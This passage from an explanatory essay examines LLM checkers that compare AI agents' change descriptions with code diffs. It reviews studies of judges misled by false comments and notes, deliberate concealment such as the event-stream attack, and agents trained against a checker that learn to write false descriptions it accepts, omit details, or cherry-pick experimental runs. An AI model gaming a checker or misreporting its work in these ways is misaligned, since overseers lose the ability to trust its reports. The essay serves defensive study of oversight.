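None of these studies used change descriptions, and nobody seems to have measured whether a model is more lenient with its own commit messages. Until somebody does, it is safer not to let an agent's own model be the only checker. Kim and colleagues, like Fiedler, recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it judges.

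### Text that influences the verdict

Claims about code in the surrounding text also influence LLM judges. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added comments to programs without changing what the programs did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 85% of incorrect Java programs, but only 66% after the researchers added a comment vouching for the code. Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect, reducing the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 87% to 60%. Asking the models to write test cases first did not remove these effects.

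The second result is less worrying for a description checker, which is meant to react when text and code disagree. The first is a problem because agents often assure readers in their descriptions that a change is complete and tested.

False comments can also change how a model interprets code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on predicting the output of short programs. Misleading comments lowered their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Models trained to reason at length did better, but they wrote two to three times as much text to resolve the contradictions.

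Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. But *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports evidence of similar effects. Judges chose between two pieces of code, and one GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests fell from 77% to 63% when the prompt included a distraction.

A judge with access to tools can still be misled. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges an agent's work and the means to check it by running code and querying databases. A false note about the outcome of an earlier review overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had copied all 200 rows of a database but still marked the work as failed. Most of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude judges were of this type, where the judge reached the correct conclusion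 while investigating but gave the verdict in the note.

Notes claiming failure usually overturned more verdicts than notes claiming success. But false claims of success overturned more in the dataset of fixes to real software projects, which is the closest of the five to pull requests.

A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of overturned verdicts from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the judge had been wrong without a note, the warning also reduced how often a note pointing to the right answer corrected it, from 30% to 12%.

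### Reading the diff before the description

A checker has to read the description, but it can first read the diff and write down what changed, much as *claimcheck* does for formal specifications.

The best evidence that the order matters comes from mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave a small model wrong answers to school-level problems. The model accepted 72% of them when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the given one if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The wrong answer was visible both times, so the improvement came from committing to an answer first.

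The improvement was smaller for code. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and a judge select one. The share of selected programs that an 8-billion-parameter judge passed was 38 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell to 23 points. The same step widened the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of its solutions were wrong.

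Change descriptions would be harder still to check. It is simple to tell whether two numbers match, but a diff can have many correct summaries, so a model has to compare the summary with the description and can make mistakes in that comparison too. Zhou did not test open-ended text.

Writing a summary first also helps more with omissions than with over-claims. For the download commit, the summary probably wouldn't mention that there is no logging, since a summary lists what a change contains. The checker would still have to look in the diff for the warning log.

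Even when the description is hidden, the author's comments remain in the code. In the download commit, the comment "Gives up after 30 seconds" could mislead the model while it writes its summary. A program could remove all comments from the diff first, and the checker could later verify them as further claims. This should counter the effects that Moon and colleagues found, but a checker that misreads the code in the same way as the writer will still produce the same false summary.

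### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

The discussion so far concerns authors who are mistaken about their own code. An author who wants to hide something knows what the code does and can write both the code and the description so that they appear to agree.

The attack on event-stream was of this kind. The library's original author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and had handed it to a volunteer who offered to maintain it. npm, the company that ran the main registry of JavaScript packages, reported in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) that the new maintainer added a package called flatmap-stream as a dependency on September 9. The package contained no harmful code until October, when a later version added encrypted code aimed at a single Bitcoin wallet, Copay.

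A checker could have pointed out the new dependency if the message had left it out. But comparing the message with the diff could not have revealed the theft, because there was no harmful code on the day of the commit. Projects that pin every dependency to an exact version have some protection, since each update requires its own commit, which somebody can examine.

Detection rates measured on accidental or artificial errors don't apply to an author who is trying to get a misleading description past the checker, because those rates are averages over errors that nobody chose for being hard to detect. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, gpt-oss-20B found nearly all the invented features but only about half of the false claims about a change's purpose. An author who had tried out the checker would misstate the purpose or make an omission that no benchmark covers.

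The author can also keep rewriting a misleading description until the checker passes it. Suppose the checker has an 80% chance of flagging each version, independently of the others. An author who can run the checker in private and write ten versions has an 89% chance that at least one passes.

Fixed rules based on the diff, such as sending every new dependency to a human reviewer, can't be evaded by rewording the description, but they cover only dangers that someone anticipated.

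### Training agents against the checker

If a company rewards an agent in training whenever a checker raises no alert, the agent may learn to write true descriptions, but it may also learn, without anyone intending it, to write false ones that the checker accepts.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a checker can be trusted on AI-written change descriptions, but Zhou ran a similar experiment with mathematics. A small model, prevented from reasoning at length, answered school problems and learned from its own verdicts on its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

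The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of them. Training with the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger model not involved in the training rose from 56% to 85%. Keeping a separate checker for audits is therefore sensible but may not be enough.

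The effect isn't inevitable, since two of the five runs showed no such inflation when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model. Its size is also limited, because the share of accepted answers can exceed the share of correct ones by at most the share of wrong ones. The inflation must therefore be small for a model that is nearly always right. If only about 2% of agents' descriptions are seriously wrong, training can't make the average description much worse. But it could still remove the alerts on that 2%, and the lower flag rate would then look like an improvement.

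Selection alone can have a similar effect. In Zhou's experiment with 16 programs per problem, the programs a small judge rated highest were hardly more likely to work than programs picked at random (29% against 27%), although the judge was far more likely to accept them. An agent that drafts several descriptions and submits the one its checker scores highest could have the same problem.

Another risk is that agents rewarded for passing a checker learn to say less. A checker that looks only for false statements would not flag the message "Update download.py". The reward would also have to penalize omissions, which are harder to judge.

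In Zhou's experiments, a reward based on the judge's own independent answer prevented the inflation, and the judge accepted almost no wrong answers. That method needs answers that a program can match exactly. For change descriptions, the closest equivalents are claims that a test or a rule can settle. A random sample that people label by hand shows whether the checker is still working.

### Tools in use in 2026

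Some code-review tools already compare descriptions with changes. CodeRabbit, a commercial service for pull requests, can check whether the title fits the change, whether the code meets the linked issue's requirements, and whether the pull request includes unrelated changes. A project can treat the results as warnings or use them to block a merge.

In 2026, engineers at Google released Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. One of its several review stages compares the code with the commit message. The developers report that it found about half of the bugs in a set of 1,000 kernel changes known to be faulty.

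But that result is about bugs in the code. Neither project seems to have published the precision or detection rate of its description checks, so a team that wants to rely on them has to label some of the alerts and some of the descriptions that passed. Researchers are unlikely to publish these figures soon. Khan and colleagues counted 31 code-review datasets from the era of language models, and 22 of them cover peer review, such as writing review comments.

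Review services also commonly write summaries of pull requests. If a project uses such a summary as the description and has the same service check it, the same model may do both the writing and the checking, which is when the two steps are most likely to share mistakes.

### Results that are not in the diff

When an agent carries out research, its descriptions may report the results of experiments, and it could exaggerate them.

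A checker that sees only the diff can't detect a false claim about experimental results. If a commit message says that a new training method raises accuracy by three points, the diff can show that the method exists and perhaps that it differs from the description. The accuracy gain would be in the records of the experiment, and a simple program could check the number against them.

A correct number can still mislead. The agent may have run the experiment ten times and reported only the best run, or compared its method with a badly tuned alternative. To detect selective reporting, a checker needs the records of every run, stored where the agent can't delete or edit them. Detecting a badly tuned alternative requires a person or another agent to tune it properly and rerun the comparison.
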